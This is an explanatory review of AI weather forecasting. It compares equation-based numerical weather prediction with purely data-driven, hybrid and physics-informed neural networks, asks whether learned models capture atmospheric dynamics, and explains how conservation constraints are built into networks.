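# Physics-informed and purely data-driven AI weather forecasting: do learned models capture atmospheric dynamics, and what does encoding physical laws add?

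## How equations and trained networks each produce a weather forecast

A computer weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and calculates the states that follow. Since 1950, forecasters have mostly done this with numerical weather prediction (NWP), in which a computer solves the physical equations of the atmosphere step by step. In the last few years, a second method has caught up. Researchers train a neural network on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's state a few hours ahead from its present state, without giving it the equations. Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences* and found that learned models often outperform the equation solvers while using much less computing power.

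It is unclear whether the networks succeed because they have learned the atmosphere's dynamics, meaning the rules by which one state of the air leads to the next, or only its usual patterns. It is also unclear how much they would gain from having physical laws built into them.

### The weather as a list of numbers

The weather state is the full set of temperature, humidity and wind values at one moment, recorded at several heights above every point on a global grid. Meteorologists usually mark the heights by air pressure instead of metres. Pressure is about 1000 hectopascals (hPa) at sea level and falls with height. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020), a public dataset for comparing learned forecasts, puts the 850 hPa level at around 1.5 km and the 500 hPa level at around 5.5 km. The height of a pressure level varies from place to place, so it is a weather variable too, and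 a dip in the 500 hPa surface marks low pressure aloft. Datasets tend to store this height as geopotential, which is roughly the height multiplied by gravity.

One state in *FuXi* (2023), a network that forecasts 15 days ahead, has five variables at 13 pressure levels and five more at or near the surface, on a grid of 721 by 1440 points. That makes 70 maps, or about 73 million numbers. States in numerical weather prediction (NWP) models are larger. In *Numerical Weather Prediction*, Lynch counts about a billion numbers for a version of the model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose forecasts are the usual benchmark for other forecasts.

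### Solving the equations

Lynch lists seven variables (three components of wind, plus pressure, density, temperature and humidity) and seven equations that tie them together. Three of the equations are Newton's second law for moving air, one for each direction:

∂V/∂t = −(V·∇)V − 2Ω×V − (1/ρ)∇p + g + F

The left side is the rate at which the wind V changes at a fixed place. The terms on the right are the wind that the flow carries in from nearby, the Coriolis force due to the Earth's rotation Ω, the push from high pressure p towards low (divided by the density ρ), gravity and friction. The other four equations express the conservation of mass, energy and water, and the gas law that links pressure, density and temperature.

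Nobody can solve this system with pen and paper, so the computer goes forward in small steps. In the simplest scheme that Lynch describes, the new value of any variable equals its value two steps ago plus its present rate of change multiplied by the time between:

Q(n+1) = Q(n−1) + 2Δt·F(n)

The step Δt cannot be as long as one likes. If a disturbance crosses more than one grid cell in a single step, the numbers grow without limit. A grid twice as fine therefore needs steps half as long, which is a large part of why NWP is expensive. (Implicit schemes escape the limit, but they have to solve a big system of equations at every step.)

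Much of the weather is also smaller than a grid cell. ECMWF solves the equations of motion for everything larger than a cell, which is about 9 km wide in its high-resolution forecasts. For the rest it uses parameterisations, which are formulas that estimate the average effect of clouds, turbulence, radiation and the land surface on a cell's temperature, moisture and wind. Luo and colleagues point out that these formulas often rest on empirical relationships drawn from limited observations, and that they introduce systematic error. Part of an NWP model is therefore already fitted to data, although by hand.

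The calculation also needs an initial condition, which forecasters build by data assimilation. This blends millions of observations with a short forecast from a few hours earlier, weighting each by its likely error. A poor initial condition can cause large forecast errors. Lewis Fry Richardson worked out a forecast from the basic equations during the First World War, and his predicted pressure change was about a hundred times too large. Lynch attributes most of the error to initial data that were inaccurate and out of balance, and very little to the method, which is essentially the one used today.

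Even good initial data contain errors, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, these errors grow until the forecast is useless. Weather centres therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. The spread among the forecasts indicates the uncertainty.

### Training a network instead

A purely data-driven model replaces the whole calculation by a single learned function:

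x(t+Δt) = N(x(t))

Here x(t) is the current weather state, Δt is typically six hours, and N is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable weights. Some models take the last two states as input. During training, a computer feeds N a state from the archive and compares the output with the state that followed. It expresses the difference as one number, the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over the archive many times. Dueben and Bauer tried the idea on a coarse grid in 2018, and the models that rival NWP date from 2022 onward.

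The archive is nearly always ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) describes it as a blend of past observations and short-range forecasts, continuous from 1940 to the present. Most developers use the data from 1979 onward. Forty years of hourly states provide about 350,000 examples, but consecutive hours are very similar. Rasp and colleagues estimated in 2020 that if a new weather situation arises once a day, the number of distinct examples is closer to 15,000.

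ERA5 is a reanalysis, made partly with an NWP model, the version that ECMWF ran in 2016. Observations correct the model in 12-hour windows. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *WeatherBench 2*, found a trace of this in the forecasts of learned models, whose errors zigzag every six hours. The first six hours of a forecast that starts at midnight UTC fall inside a single window, so the network only has to imitate the ECMWF model. The next six hours cross into a new window, so the network must also predict the correction from new observations, which is harder. These networks were not given the equations, but they learned from data produced partly with them. This hardly matters for winds and pressure at upper levels, where ERA5 is close to the truth, but it matters more for rain, where ERA5 can differ a lot from rain gauge measurements.

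To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as the next input. Forty six-hour steps make a ten-day rollout. Errors compound because, after the first step, the input is the network's own slightly wrong forecast instead of ERA5 data. In 2020 Rasp and colleagues chained the six-hour steps of a simple network and got reasonable forecasts for about a day and a half, after which the errors grew rapidly. At five days the error in 500 hPa geopotential was 1559 m²/s², worse than the 1075 from always forecasting the long-term average. A network of the same design that predicted five days ahead in a single step had an error of 757.

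Developers have since found ways around this. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's 2023 model, trained on rollouts of up to 12 steps, so the loss included the error it accumulated over three days. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) was first trained on shorter forecasts and then fine-tuned on rollouts of eight steps. Huawei's Pangu-Weather has four networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and combines them to use as few steps as possible. A 31-hour forecast takes one 24-hour step, one 6-hour step and one 1-hour step. After training, a forecast takes little computing. GraphCast needs about a minute on one chip, while ECMWF's model needs about 52 minutes on 64 computing nodes of 128 cores each for a 15-day run.

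Learned models differ in how much physics they include. A physics-informed model is a network with some physical law written into its loss, architecture or output. *Machine learning for numerical weather and climate modelling* (de Burgh-Day and Leeuwenburg, 2023) lists such constraints among the things that have made learned models more stable. A hybrid model, such as Google's NeuralGCM, solves the large-scale equations numerically and learns only the remaining processes from data. A purely data-driven model is a network with no physical equation in its design or loss, though its inputs may still include facts about the Earth. For example, a developer may give the network the latitude of each grid point, which helps it pick up the Coriolis effect, but the network must still learn that effect from the data.

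### Scores, and why squared error blurs

Three scores are common in the literature. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with grid cells weighted by area. Anomaly correlation measures how well the forecast's departures from the normal weather for the date match the real departures. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a forecast that only repeats the normal weather. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates an ensemble. It is the average distance of the members from the outcome, minus half their average distance from one another, and lower is better.

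Most of the early models trained on squared error, which is RMSE before the root, and this has a side effect. Suppose that a storm will bring winds of 30 m/s either to town A or to town B, with equal chances, while the other town gets 10 m/s. A forecaster who commits to A is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 m/s in both towns the other half, for an average squared error of 200. A forecaster who predicts 20 m/s in both towns is always wrong by 10, for a squared error of 100. The second forecast wins, and it describes weather that cannot happen. In general

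E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − E[Y])²

where x is the forecast and Y the uncertain outcome. The first term is out of the forecaster's hands and the second vanishes when x is the mean of all the outcomes that are still possible. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) draws the consequence for evaluation: a blurry forecast can have a good RMSE and still miss the extremes.

In 2023 Rasp and colleagues measured this blur and found that most of the learned models they compared lost small-scale variation in wind and humidity between six hours and three days ahead, then lost no more. This is consistent with the models' training, which counted errors over one to three days. GraphCast's wind speeds were also too low on average, although its eastward and northward wind components showed no such bias when measured separately. Averaging produces this effect, since a west wind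 and an east wind of equal strength average to a calm, but Pangu-Weather did not have the same problem, so averaging may not be the whole explanation. Some developers now report sharpness alongside accuracy. *WeatherMesh-3* (2025), for instance, includes a blur score based on how much variation remains at a wavelength of 500 km, about the size of a hurricane.

Probabilistic models avoid the blur by producing many different forecasts instead of one compromise. One method is to feed the network random numbers, so that each run comes out differently, and to train it on CRPS instead of squared error. In the two-town example, an ensemble whose members all predict 20 m/s has a CRPS of 10 at each town. An ensemble in which half the members predict 30 and half predict 10 has a CRPS of 5, which is better, because the formula lowers the score when members differ. Another method is diffusion, in which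 a network starts from random noise and removes it in stages, guided by the present state, until a plausible weather state is left. Researchers also combine the two, as in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026). However, CRPS is calculated separately for each place, so a good score does not guarantee that the parts of a forecast map fit together.

### Two balances

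Physics does demand that the pieces fit together, and two of its demands are simple enough to check with a calculator.

Geostrophic balance concerns the wind. Air starts to move from high pressure towards low, the Coriolis force turns it (to the right in the northern hemisphere), and it ends up blowing along the height contours with the two forces nearly equal. The wind speed follows from the slope of a pressure surface:

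G = (g/f)·(Δz/Δd), with f = 1.458×10⁻⁴ s⁻¹ × sin(latitude)

Here g is 9.8 m/s² and Δz is the change in height over the distance Δd. At 45° latitude f is 1.03×10⁻⁴ per second, so a height difference of 60 m over 500 km implies a wind of about 11 m/s. This approximate balance holds best above the lowest kilometre or so, where friction is weak, and for large systems with fairly straight contours. It fails near the equator, where f goes to zero, and for small, violent systems. LibreTexts' *Horizontal Winds* puts the ratio of the air's acceleration to the Coriolis force at about 0.1 for a mid-latitude cyclone and about 10,000 for a tornado.

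Hydrostatic balance concerns the vertical. The pressure at any height supports the weight of the air above, so that Δp = −ρgΔz over a thin layer. Warm air is less dense, and a warm layer between two given pressures must be thicker than a cold one. With the gas law this becomes

Δz = (R/g)·T·ln(p₁/p₂)

where T is the layer's mean temperature and LibreTexts' *Hypsometric Equation* gives R/g as 29.3 m per kelvin. Between 1000 and 500 hPa the logarithm is 0.693, so each extra kelvin makes the layer about 20 m thicker.

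Together, the two balances link temperature, height and wind. In an example from University of Washington lecture notes, the layer between 1000 and 500 hPa averages 270 K over Oakland and 260 K over Seattle. If the 1000 hPa surface is level, the 500 hPa surface is 203 m lower over Seattle. By the geostrophic formula, that slope implies a wind from the west. An NWP model keeps the three variables consistent because they all obey the same equations. A data-driven network outputs them as separate numbers that are linked only through its training.

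### What "learned the dynamics" can mean

In 2020 Rasp and colleagues called it an open and highly debated question whether networks can learn a good representation of atmospheric physics. Part of the trouble is that people mean different things by it. At least five claims are in circulation:

- The forecasts are accurate for years that the training left out. RMSE, anomaly correlation and CRPS measure this.
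- The model responds rightly to disturbances. If one adds a patch of warm air to the initial condition, the forecast changes in the way the equations imply, at the right speed and in the right places.
- The forecasts respect balances and budgets. Wind fits the height field, thickness fits temperature, and the totals of air, water and energy change only by what enters or leaves.
- The model succeeds outside its training data, on a storm stronger than any in the archive or in a warmer climate.
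- The network represents physical quantities internally, so that one could find something like the rotation of the air in its inner layers even though no one supplied it.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The blurred forecast of the two towns is accurate by RMSE but physically impossible. A blurred forecast can also be balanced, because both balance formulas are linear and the average of many balanced states is therefore balanced. Nor does obeying the equations guarantee accuracy. When ECMWF's own model was run on a coarse grid of about 310 km, its five-day error in 500 hPa geopotential was 743 m²/s², compared with 334 for the operational version and 816 for a forecast of the average weather for that time of year. De Burgh-Day and Leeuwenburg note that a neural network can in theory approximate any function, and so any physical process, but may not generalise to weather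 outside the range of its training data.

The distinctions matter most for warnings. People use forecasts three to five days ahead to prepare for floods, heatwaves and damaging winds, but the events that hurt them most are rare and so barely affect average scores. In the 2023 comparison, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast predicted the track of Hurricane Laura, the most damaging of the 2020 season, fairly well, but made the storm too weak in both pressure and wind. That is a single storm and an early generation of models, but Luo and colleagues still hold that most purely data-driven models are less reliable in unprecedented conditions because their designs lack conservation laws and balances. Forecasters also have no past scores to judge the models by in such conditions.

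## The case that data alone are enough

The best argument for leaving the equations out of a network starts from the equations. They give the rate of change of each variable from the values that all the variables have at that moment, so the present state of the atmosphere determines the next one. There is therefore a function Φ such that

x(t+Δt) = Φ(x(t))

and an NWP model is one way of computing it. A network that comes close to Φ will make nearly the same forecasts, whether or not anyone could find Newton's second law in its weights.

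### Why forty years of weather might be enough

In practice x omits details such as single clouds and gusts, so two atmospheres with the same x can develop differently. If these omissions mattered much, the weather of the preceding hours should provide useful information about them. Rasp and Thuerey (2020), in *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations*, gave their network the weather from 6 and 12 hours earlier as well as the present weather, and the scores improved only marginally. The present weather seems to contain most of the information needed for a forecast on their coarse grid.

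A bigger worry is that Φ takes in millions of numbers, and no archive covers more than a tiny share of their possible combinations. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) quotes an estimate that 10³⁰ years of data would be needed.

A model doesn't have to learn Φ for the whole globe at once. In an hour, sound travels about 1,200 km and the air in a strong jet stream about 180 km, so the weather over Paris an hour from now depends on conditions within about 1,200 km, and conditions over Tokyo can be ignored. The same physical laws also apply in both places. A small network can therefore predict the change at one grid point from the conditions at and around it, then use the same weights at every other point. Each weather map then supplies as many training examples as it has grid points. These examples overlap and resemble one another, so they contain less information than their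 number suggests, but a single map still includes fronts, trade winds, storms and calm highs in many different arrangements.

Most later designs use some version of this. GraphCast, for example, repeatedly updates each point on a mesh using information from neighbouring points. *Inductive biases in deep learning models for weather prediction* (2023) likens this to a learned finite element method (a standard way of solving equations patch by patch), though GraphCast contains no explicit physics.

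Although the laws are the same everywhere, conditions vary by location, so developers tend to tell the network where each point is. But the network can then also learn facts about climate, such as that pressure near Iceland is usually low, which would help the forecast even if the network had learned no dynamics.

### A test where the equations are known

Dueben and Bauer (2018), in *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models*, put the idea to an early test. Both worked at ECMWF, and they began with a toy atmosphere whose equations they knew. This was a three-level version of Lorenz'95, a system that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz devised for studying predictability. It has 8 large-scale variables X arranged in a ring, 64 medium-scale variables Y and 512 small-scale variables Z. With the constants that Dueben and Bauer chose, each large-scale variable obeys

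dX_k/dt = X_{k−1}(X_{k+1} − X_{k−2}) − X_k + 20 − Σ_j Y_{j,k}

The product couples neighbours on the ring, −X_k is a damping term, and the constant 20 drives the system hard enough to make it chaotic. The sum is the effect on X_k of its eight medium-scale variables, which are also coupled to the small-scale ones.

Running the full system produced 2 million training pairs, each consisting of the large-scale state at one time step and at the next. The networks never received Y or Z. A global network took all eight X values and predicted all eight changes. A local network took X_{k−2}, X_{k−1}, X_k and X_{k+1}, predicted the change in X_k alone, and ran eight times to update the ring. The local network had roughly 500 weights, compared with 32,000 for the global one, and each pair gave it eight training examples instead of one.

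Dueben and Bauer also ran the true equation for X with the Y term deleted, which imitates an NWP model that neither resolves small scales nor parameterises them. These truncated equations were more accurate than the global network. They were also more accurate than the local network early in the forecast, but later the local network had the smaller error, probably because it had learned from the data the average effect of the Y variables, which the truncated equations lacked. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* similarly describes present-day weather networks as learning their parameterisations implicitly.

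However, this result also depended on knowledge of the equation. Dueben and Bauer knew which variables interact, so they gave the local network exactly the four X variables that appear in the equation. The network that had to learn the interactions from data did worst. They were not very impressed with the local network either, because in principle it should have matched the equation, also learned the effect of Y, and so performed best from the start. They wrote that they had not managed to get close to the best possible result and did not know how to use their knowledge of the equation to design a better network.

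### The first toy forecast of the globe

The real-atmosphere experiment used a single variable, the height of the 500 hPa surface, on a 6° grid of 60 by 31 points. The training data were 67,200 hourly maps from ERA5, covering January 2010 to August 2017. The networks predicted the change over the next hour, and a standard time-stepping formula from numerical modelling combined these hourly changes into a forecast.

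Again, a global network took in the whole map, and a local one took in a square of 3×3 to 9×9 points (a stencil) around the point to be updated. The local network also received latitude, longitude, time of day and time of year. The layer sizes in the paper imply that the global network had about 17 million weights, fitted to 67,200 examples. The local network with the largest stencil had about 29,000 weights and more than 90 million overlapping examples.

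Over five days the local network beat persistence, which is the forecast that nothing will change, while the global network was hardly better than persistence. The local network also beat a very coarse run of ECMWF's own model at the beginning of the forecast, but this comparison favored the network. The coarse model's data had to be converted to the 6° grid, so its forecasts, unlike the network's, started with an error. ECMWF's operational forecast was much more accurate than either the local network or the coarse run. The results are averages over only ten forecasts, some of them for dates in the training data.

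A stencil cannot work at the poles, where the grid lines meet, so Dueben and Bauer trained special networks for the polar rows. With 7×7 and 9×9 stencils, chequerboard patterns grew near the poles and ruined the forecast. When they held the polar rows fixed instead, the forecasts stayed stable for up to about two weeks, and no configuration lasted longer. Adding temperature near the ground as a second variable did not improve the height forecasts.

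The length of the time step mattered a great deal. They first tried to predict 6 or 24 hours ahead in a single step, with little success. An explicit NWP scheme on such a grid would need much shorter steps, so they switched to hourly data, which improved the results significantly. They expected finer grids to need even shorter steps, as in NWP.

The local network had no wind data, but it could still move weather systems because, outside the tropics, geostrophic balance makes the wind follow from the height field. The first computer forecasts, in 1950, relied on the same shortcut. Their equation, the barotropic vorticity equation, also used only the 500 hPa height. The network had therefore probably learned something like a rough version of that simplified equation, valid for balanced weather, rather than the laws of motion.

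*Can machines learn to predict weather?* (Weyn, Durran and Caruana, 2019) reports that neural networks predicted the growth and decay of weather systems. The barotropic equation, by contrast, carries the rotation of the air from place to place but cannot make a storm grow. The networks also received the thickness of the layer between 700 and 300 hPa, which gave them some information about temperature. Their forecasts are fairly good evidence that a network can learn a physical process that nobody programmed into it.

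### What Dueben and Bauer concluded, and what others cite them for

They showed that a network could produce global forecasts, but only of one slowly varying field on a very coarse grid. They thought it an open question whether such systems would ever compete with NWP, and expected them to struggle with medium- and long-range forecasts and climate prediction. They predicted that developers would need to know a lot about the atmosphere to design the networks, and that a network that takes its own output as input would need to satisfy conservation laws.

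They argued that a network that shares its weights across locations is more likely to be consistent with physical laws because it trains on many different physical situations. It should also cope better with a changing climate, they argued, since the future weather of one place may resemble the present weather of another. But they offered this as a reason to prefer one design over another, and did not test whether their network obeyed any physical law. They also noted that the argument fails for an ice-free Arctic summer, which would be unlike anything in the archive.

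Later summaries of the study don't quite agree. Rasp and Thuerey list it among the first studies to show the "general feasibility" of data-driven forecasting for the medium range, which is the range that Dueben and Bauer doubted. Rasp and colleagues, including Dueben, write in the 2020 WeatherBench paper that the network could not beat the coarse physical model, but they omit its early lead. Researchers still cite the study, for example in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025). Its results better support a narrow claim, that a small shared network learns far more from a given archive than a large one that has to take in the whole globe. They are weaker evidence that networks implicitly learn the dynamics, though it is easy to read them as proof of that.

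### Rasp and Thuerey's doubts

Two years later, Rasp and Thuerey trained a much deeper network on a 5.6° grid, first on 150 years of simulated weather from a climate model and then on ERA5. Its inputs included temperature, wind and humidity at seven levels. It predicted the weather at the target time directly instead of chaining short steps. Its best five-day error in 500 hPa geopotential was 499 m²/s², still higher than the errors of ECMWF's model, which were 463 m²/s² on a grid of about 210 km and 334 m²/s² in the operational version.

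They thought the remaining gap was unlikely to close with data alone, because there was not enough data. As evidence, they noted that larger networks did better but with diminishing returns, and increasingly overfitted the training years. Climate simulations could add examples, but existing ones were too coarse to train a network at the 10 km resolution of NWP. In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021) were a little more open. They called it "not inconceivable" that numerical models would one day become obsolete, but thought this would take several fundamental breakthroughs.

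One of Rasp and Thuerey's results supports the data-only view more than they suggested. A network trained purely on the climate simulation forecast the real 500 hPa geopotential five days ahead with the same error (561) as a network trained purely on ERA5. A network that had only memorised past weather maps should not be able to do that, so this one must have learned something that the simulated and real atmospheres have in common. That could be the usual patterns of the general circulation as well as its dynamics, and the simulated weather itself came from an equation solver.

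Rasp and Thuerey also checked whether the network's predictions had a physical basis. For a chosen output, such as the 850 hPa temperature over London three days ahead, they calculated how much a small change in each input would alter it. On average, the results were sensible. The region that affected the London forecast stretched further west as the forecast got longer, as expected where weather systems travel east. For Barbados, in the trade winds, the region was rounder. In individual forecasts, though, the London temperature sometimes depended on conditions as far away as Hawaii, although studies with physical models suggest that a disturbance needs five or six days just to cross the Atlantic. Their explanation was that a pattern over the Pacific may happen to coincide, in the training years, with a pattern over eastern North America that does affect Europe, and nothing stopped the network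 from using the wrong one.

The three-day jump contributed a lot to this failure. A model that takes short steps must pass an influence from Hawaii to London through the places in between. Rasp and Thuerey's network had enough layers to connect any two longitudes directly, so it lost most of the benefit of locality. The long jump probably also made the shortage of data worse. By their reasoning, possible outcomes spread more widely in a longer forecast, and a network needs more examples to learn their average. They had tried short steps with the same design, but the errors compounded.

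### How the gap closed

The gap closed within about three years. According to *Diffusion Precipitation Generation with Medium-range Weather Forecasting* (2026), Pangu-Weather was the first AI model to surpass the accuracy of traditional NWP. GraphCast followed, and then Google DeepMind's GenCast, which uses diffusion to make ensembles, surpassed traditional NWP in probabilistic forecasting. These models still trained on ERA5, the archive that Rasp and Thuerey had used, but at its full resolution. A full-resolution map has about 500 times as many grid points as theirs and so provides many more local examples, which may partly explain why the shortage they feared did not stop progress. Training on rollouts also helped reduce the errors that build up over repeated short steps.

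ECMWF now runs a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its equation solver, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The single-forecast version of AIFS became operational in February 2025 and the ensemble version in July 2025. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that AIFS errors in the medium range are typically 5–15% lower than those of IFS for most variables, aloft and near the ground. For precipitation the gain is about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. AIFS also places tropical cyclones more accurately but tends to make them too weak. This comparison is more convincing than a developer's test of its own product against a rival because ECMWF has an interest in both models.

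Strictly speaking, AIFS is no longer purely data-driven. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a new final layer that prevents impossible values such as negative rain. But AIFS is still not required to conserve mass or energy, so beating NWP in the medium range did not require the conservation constraint that Dueben and Bauer expected to be essential.

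The best recent evidence for the data-only view is a model with hardly any specialised design. In *U-Cast*, Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026) made only small changes to a U-Net, a standard image network that combines nearby points layer by layer. One change was to join the eastern and western edges of the map. They credit the model's success to atmospheric dynamics being mostly local over short times. The model takes 12-hour steps, and training it takes the equivalent of less than 12 days on a single chip. They tested forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. The table gives CRPS for 500 hPa geopotential, in m²/s², where lower is better.

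| Model | Type | 1 day | 3 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | Equation solver | 22.4 | 58.3 | 262 |
| GenCast | Purely data-driven | 20.2 | 54.3 | 254 |
| U-Cast (four networks combined) | Purely data-driven | 19.6 | 53.5 | 253 |
| NeuralGCM | Hybrid | 22.9 | 54.6 | 254 |

Across all variables and forecast lengths, U-Cast beat the IFS ensemble in 93% of cases, by 5% on average. The learned models differ little, and by day ten GenCast, U-Cast and the hybrid NeuralGCM are practically tied. Including an equation solver in a model therefore makes little difference on this measure.

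Some of the problems that Dueben and Bauer described eight years ago remain. U-Cast produces artefacts near the poles, and its forecasts become unstable after about 20 days. Rühling Cachay and colleagues suspect that the artefacts come from treating the globe as a flat image, and they suggest training on rollouts to address the instability. ECMWF, however, has begun experimental learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead, as Snell (2026) reports in *AIFS-SUBS*.

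As of late 2026, Google has the best scores. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) compared their new model with the second version of the AIFS ensemble on live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026. The new model's CRPS for variables aloft was about 10% lower on average over the first week of lead time. Six weeks is a short test, but a full year of forecasts for 2024 also showed a medium-range gain of roughly 5% over Google's previous model, WeatherNext 2. That gain is equivalent to about six hours of extra lead time and came little more than a year after WeatherNext 2, whereas NWP has traditionally gained about a day of lead time per decade.

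The same tests show how much a score can depend on the observations used to check the forecast. For rain in the first days of the forecast, WeatherNext 3 cut CRPS by up to 60% relative to WeatherNext 2 and the IFS ensemble when scored against a satellite product it had trained on. The cut was up to 30% against American radar and up to 10% against rain gauges. The developers left the heaviest rain for future work because such events are too rare to score reliably.

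Hurricane forecasts can be checked without relying on ECMWF's analyses. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) uses figures from a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. By early September, Google DeepMind's model had predicted the 2026 season's storm tracks more accurately than every other public model and the center's official forecasts, in both the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific.

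### What the scores settle and what they leave open

There was enough data for neural networks to beat conventional physics-based models at medium-range forecasting without containing any equations of motion, so the sceptics of 2018 to 2021 were wrong about that range. Memorising past weather cannot explain this result, because the networks are tested on years excluded from their training data and no two global weather maps are alike.

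"Data alone" still overstates how independent learned models are of physical ones. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), the leading learned models rely on physical models for the reanalysis they train on, usually for their initial conditions, and often for extra inputs to forecasts several weeks ahead. Learned models would therefore get worse if the physical models did. This dependence may lessen, as WeatherNext 3 already takes in satellite images directly, though it still needs an ECMWF analysis to start from. ECMWF is also testing a system that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis, as its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes.

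It is harder to tell which function the networks have learned. The archive contains only states that have occurred in the atmosphere, and many functions match Φ on those states but differ from it elsewhere. For instance, wind and height are closely related in ordinary weather. A network could therefore predict a storm's movement from the height field, as Dueben and Bauer's did, and make little use of its wind data. This would barely lower its scores, and the flaw would show only in a state where wind and height did not have their usual relationship. Rühling Cachay and colleagues warn that their model, U-Cast, contains no explicit physical laws and should not be expected to do well in conditions such as a future climate.

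ECMWF saw a mild case of this in 2026, when it changed how it produces its analyses. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the first version of AIFS did noticeably worse when it started from the new analyses, with errors in temperature near the ground up to 20% larger. More training on the new analyses removed nearly all of the loss. This shows that some of AIFS's skill depended on the quirks of one particular set of input data. It doesn't show that AIFS lacked dynamics, because an NWP model can also do worse when it starts from another model's analysis.

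Clare and colleagues also found a physical fault that did not show up in the scores. In the tropics, air rises near the equator and sinks further north and south, a pattern called the Hadley circulation. The first version of AIFS outscored ECMWF's equation solver even though it did not form this circulation properly and its vertical winds were too strong at the top of the atmosphere. Its developers had deliberately given vertical wind a low weight in the training loss. The second version got the circulation right, but this did not lead directly to better scores.

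## The case for building physical laws into the network

Advocates of physics-informed models had warned about faults like the malformed Hadley circulation in the first version of AIFS. In *Physics-informed machine learning*, Kashinath, Mustafa and colleagues (2021) argued that off-the-shelf networks do not necessarily obey the laws governing a physical system, and that they generalise poorly to situations outside their training. They surveyed ten case studies in which researchers built physical knowledge into networks for weather and climate, and credited the approach with greater physical consistency, shorter training, more efficient use of data and better generalisation.

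Both criticisms follow from how training works. A forecast that creates a little water out of nothing may score almost as well as one that doesn't, and training on the archive cannot rule out functions that fail only in atmospheric states the archive doesn't contain. Conservation laws hold in those states too, so requiring the network to obey them rules out some of the wrong functions in advance and leaves it less to learn from the data.

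Trust was another motive. In a 2020 interview with Berkeley Lab, Kashinath said scientists' main objection to neural networks was that they are black boxes, and he hoped that networks designed around known physics would be easier to interpret and rely on.

*Incorporating Physics and Domain Knowledge into Deep Learning* (Kashinath, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020), an earlier abstract of the survey, describes two main routes, which are adding physics-based regularisation terms to the training loss and designing the architecture around the physics. It applies them to imitating physical processes, adding fine detail to coarse data, and forecasting. A loss term is a soft constraint that the trained network can still break, while a change to the architecture can impose a hard constraint that always holds.

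### Penalties in the loss

Suppose that a network predicts how much air each of three layers gains or loses, and that no air enters or leaves the three layers as a whole. The changes must then sum to zero. If the network predicts (+2, −1, +0.5), the sum is +1.5, so the network has invented 1.5 units of air. A soft constraint turns this surplus into a penalty:

L = (1 − α)·MSE + α·P

MSE is the mean squared error against the true changes, P is the penalty (here 1.5² = 2.25), and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the penalty counts. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error and the surplus together. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) used a loss of this form.

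A developer can calculate the penalty P from the network's input and output alone, so it can be applied to cases that nobody has measured. *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)* (Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues, 2017) did this for lake temperature, using the known relationships between temperature, density and depth to keep predictions physically consistent even where there were no measurements to train on.

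The penalty can also contain a whole equation of motion. The developer substitutes the network's output into the equation and penalises any difference between the two sides. *Towards Physics-informed Deep Learning for Turbulent Flow Prediction* (Wang, Kashinath and colleagues, 2019) tested an existing model of this type on simulated turbulence. The model fitted the training data closely but performed poorly on other data. Its inputs were positions and times, so it learned a description of one flow, whereas a forecasting model needs a rule for computing the next state from any current one.

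The weight of the penalty is hard to choose. The fluid in the turbulence simulation cannot be compressed, so its divergence, the net outflow from any point, should be zero everywhere. When Wang, Kashinath and colleagues added a penalty on divergence to their own network, the forecasts improved. When the penalty was too strong, small eddies disappeared and the RMSE rose. This is probably because blurring the forecast is an easy way to reduce the penalty, since a smooth flow changes little from point to point and so has little divergence.

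### Conservation layers

A hard constraint corrects the output itself. In the three-layer example, a final step can subtract a third of the 1.5 surplus, or 0.5, from each layer. The prediction (+2, −1, +0.5) becomes (+1.5, −1.5, 0), which sums to zero. This step has no adjustable weights and applies to every output, so the layers sum to zero even for inputs unlike the training data.

Suppose the true changes were (+2, −2, 0). The correction lowers the sum of squared errors from 1.25 to 0.5. This reduction of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 is the same for any true changes that sum to zero. However, the prediction for the first layer was exactly right and is now wrong by 0.5, because the law determines the total error but not how much of it came from each layer. The benefit also depends on the training data obeying the law. ERA5 does so only approximately, because the totals of air and water can shift whenever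 observations correct the model.

Beucler and colleagues used a different layer, which calculates a few of the outputs from the conservation laws after the network predicts the rest. In the example, the network would predict +2 and −1, and the layer would set the third value to −1. The total balances, but the summed squared error rises to 2 because the net error in the predicted values carries over to the calculated one. They kept the layer in place during training so that the network could adapt to it. The calculated outputs still had systematically larger errors, but giving those outputs more weight in the loss could correct this.

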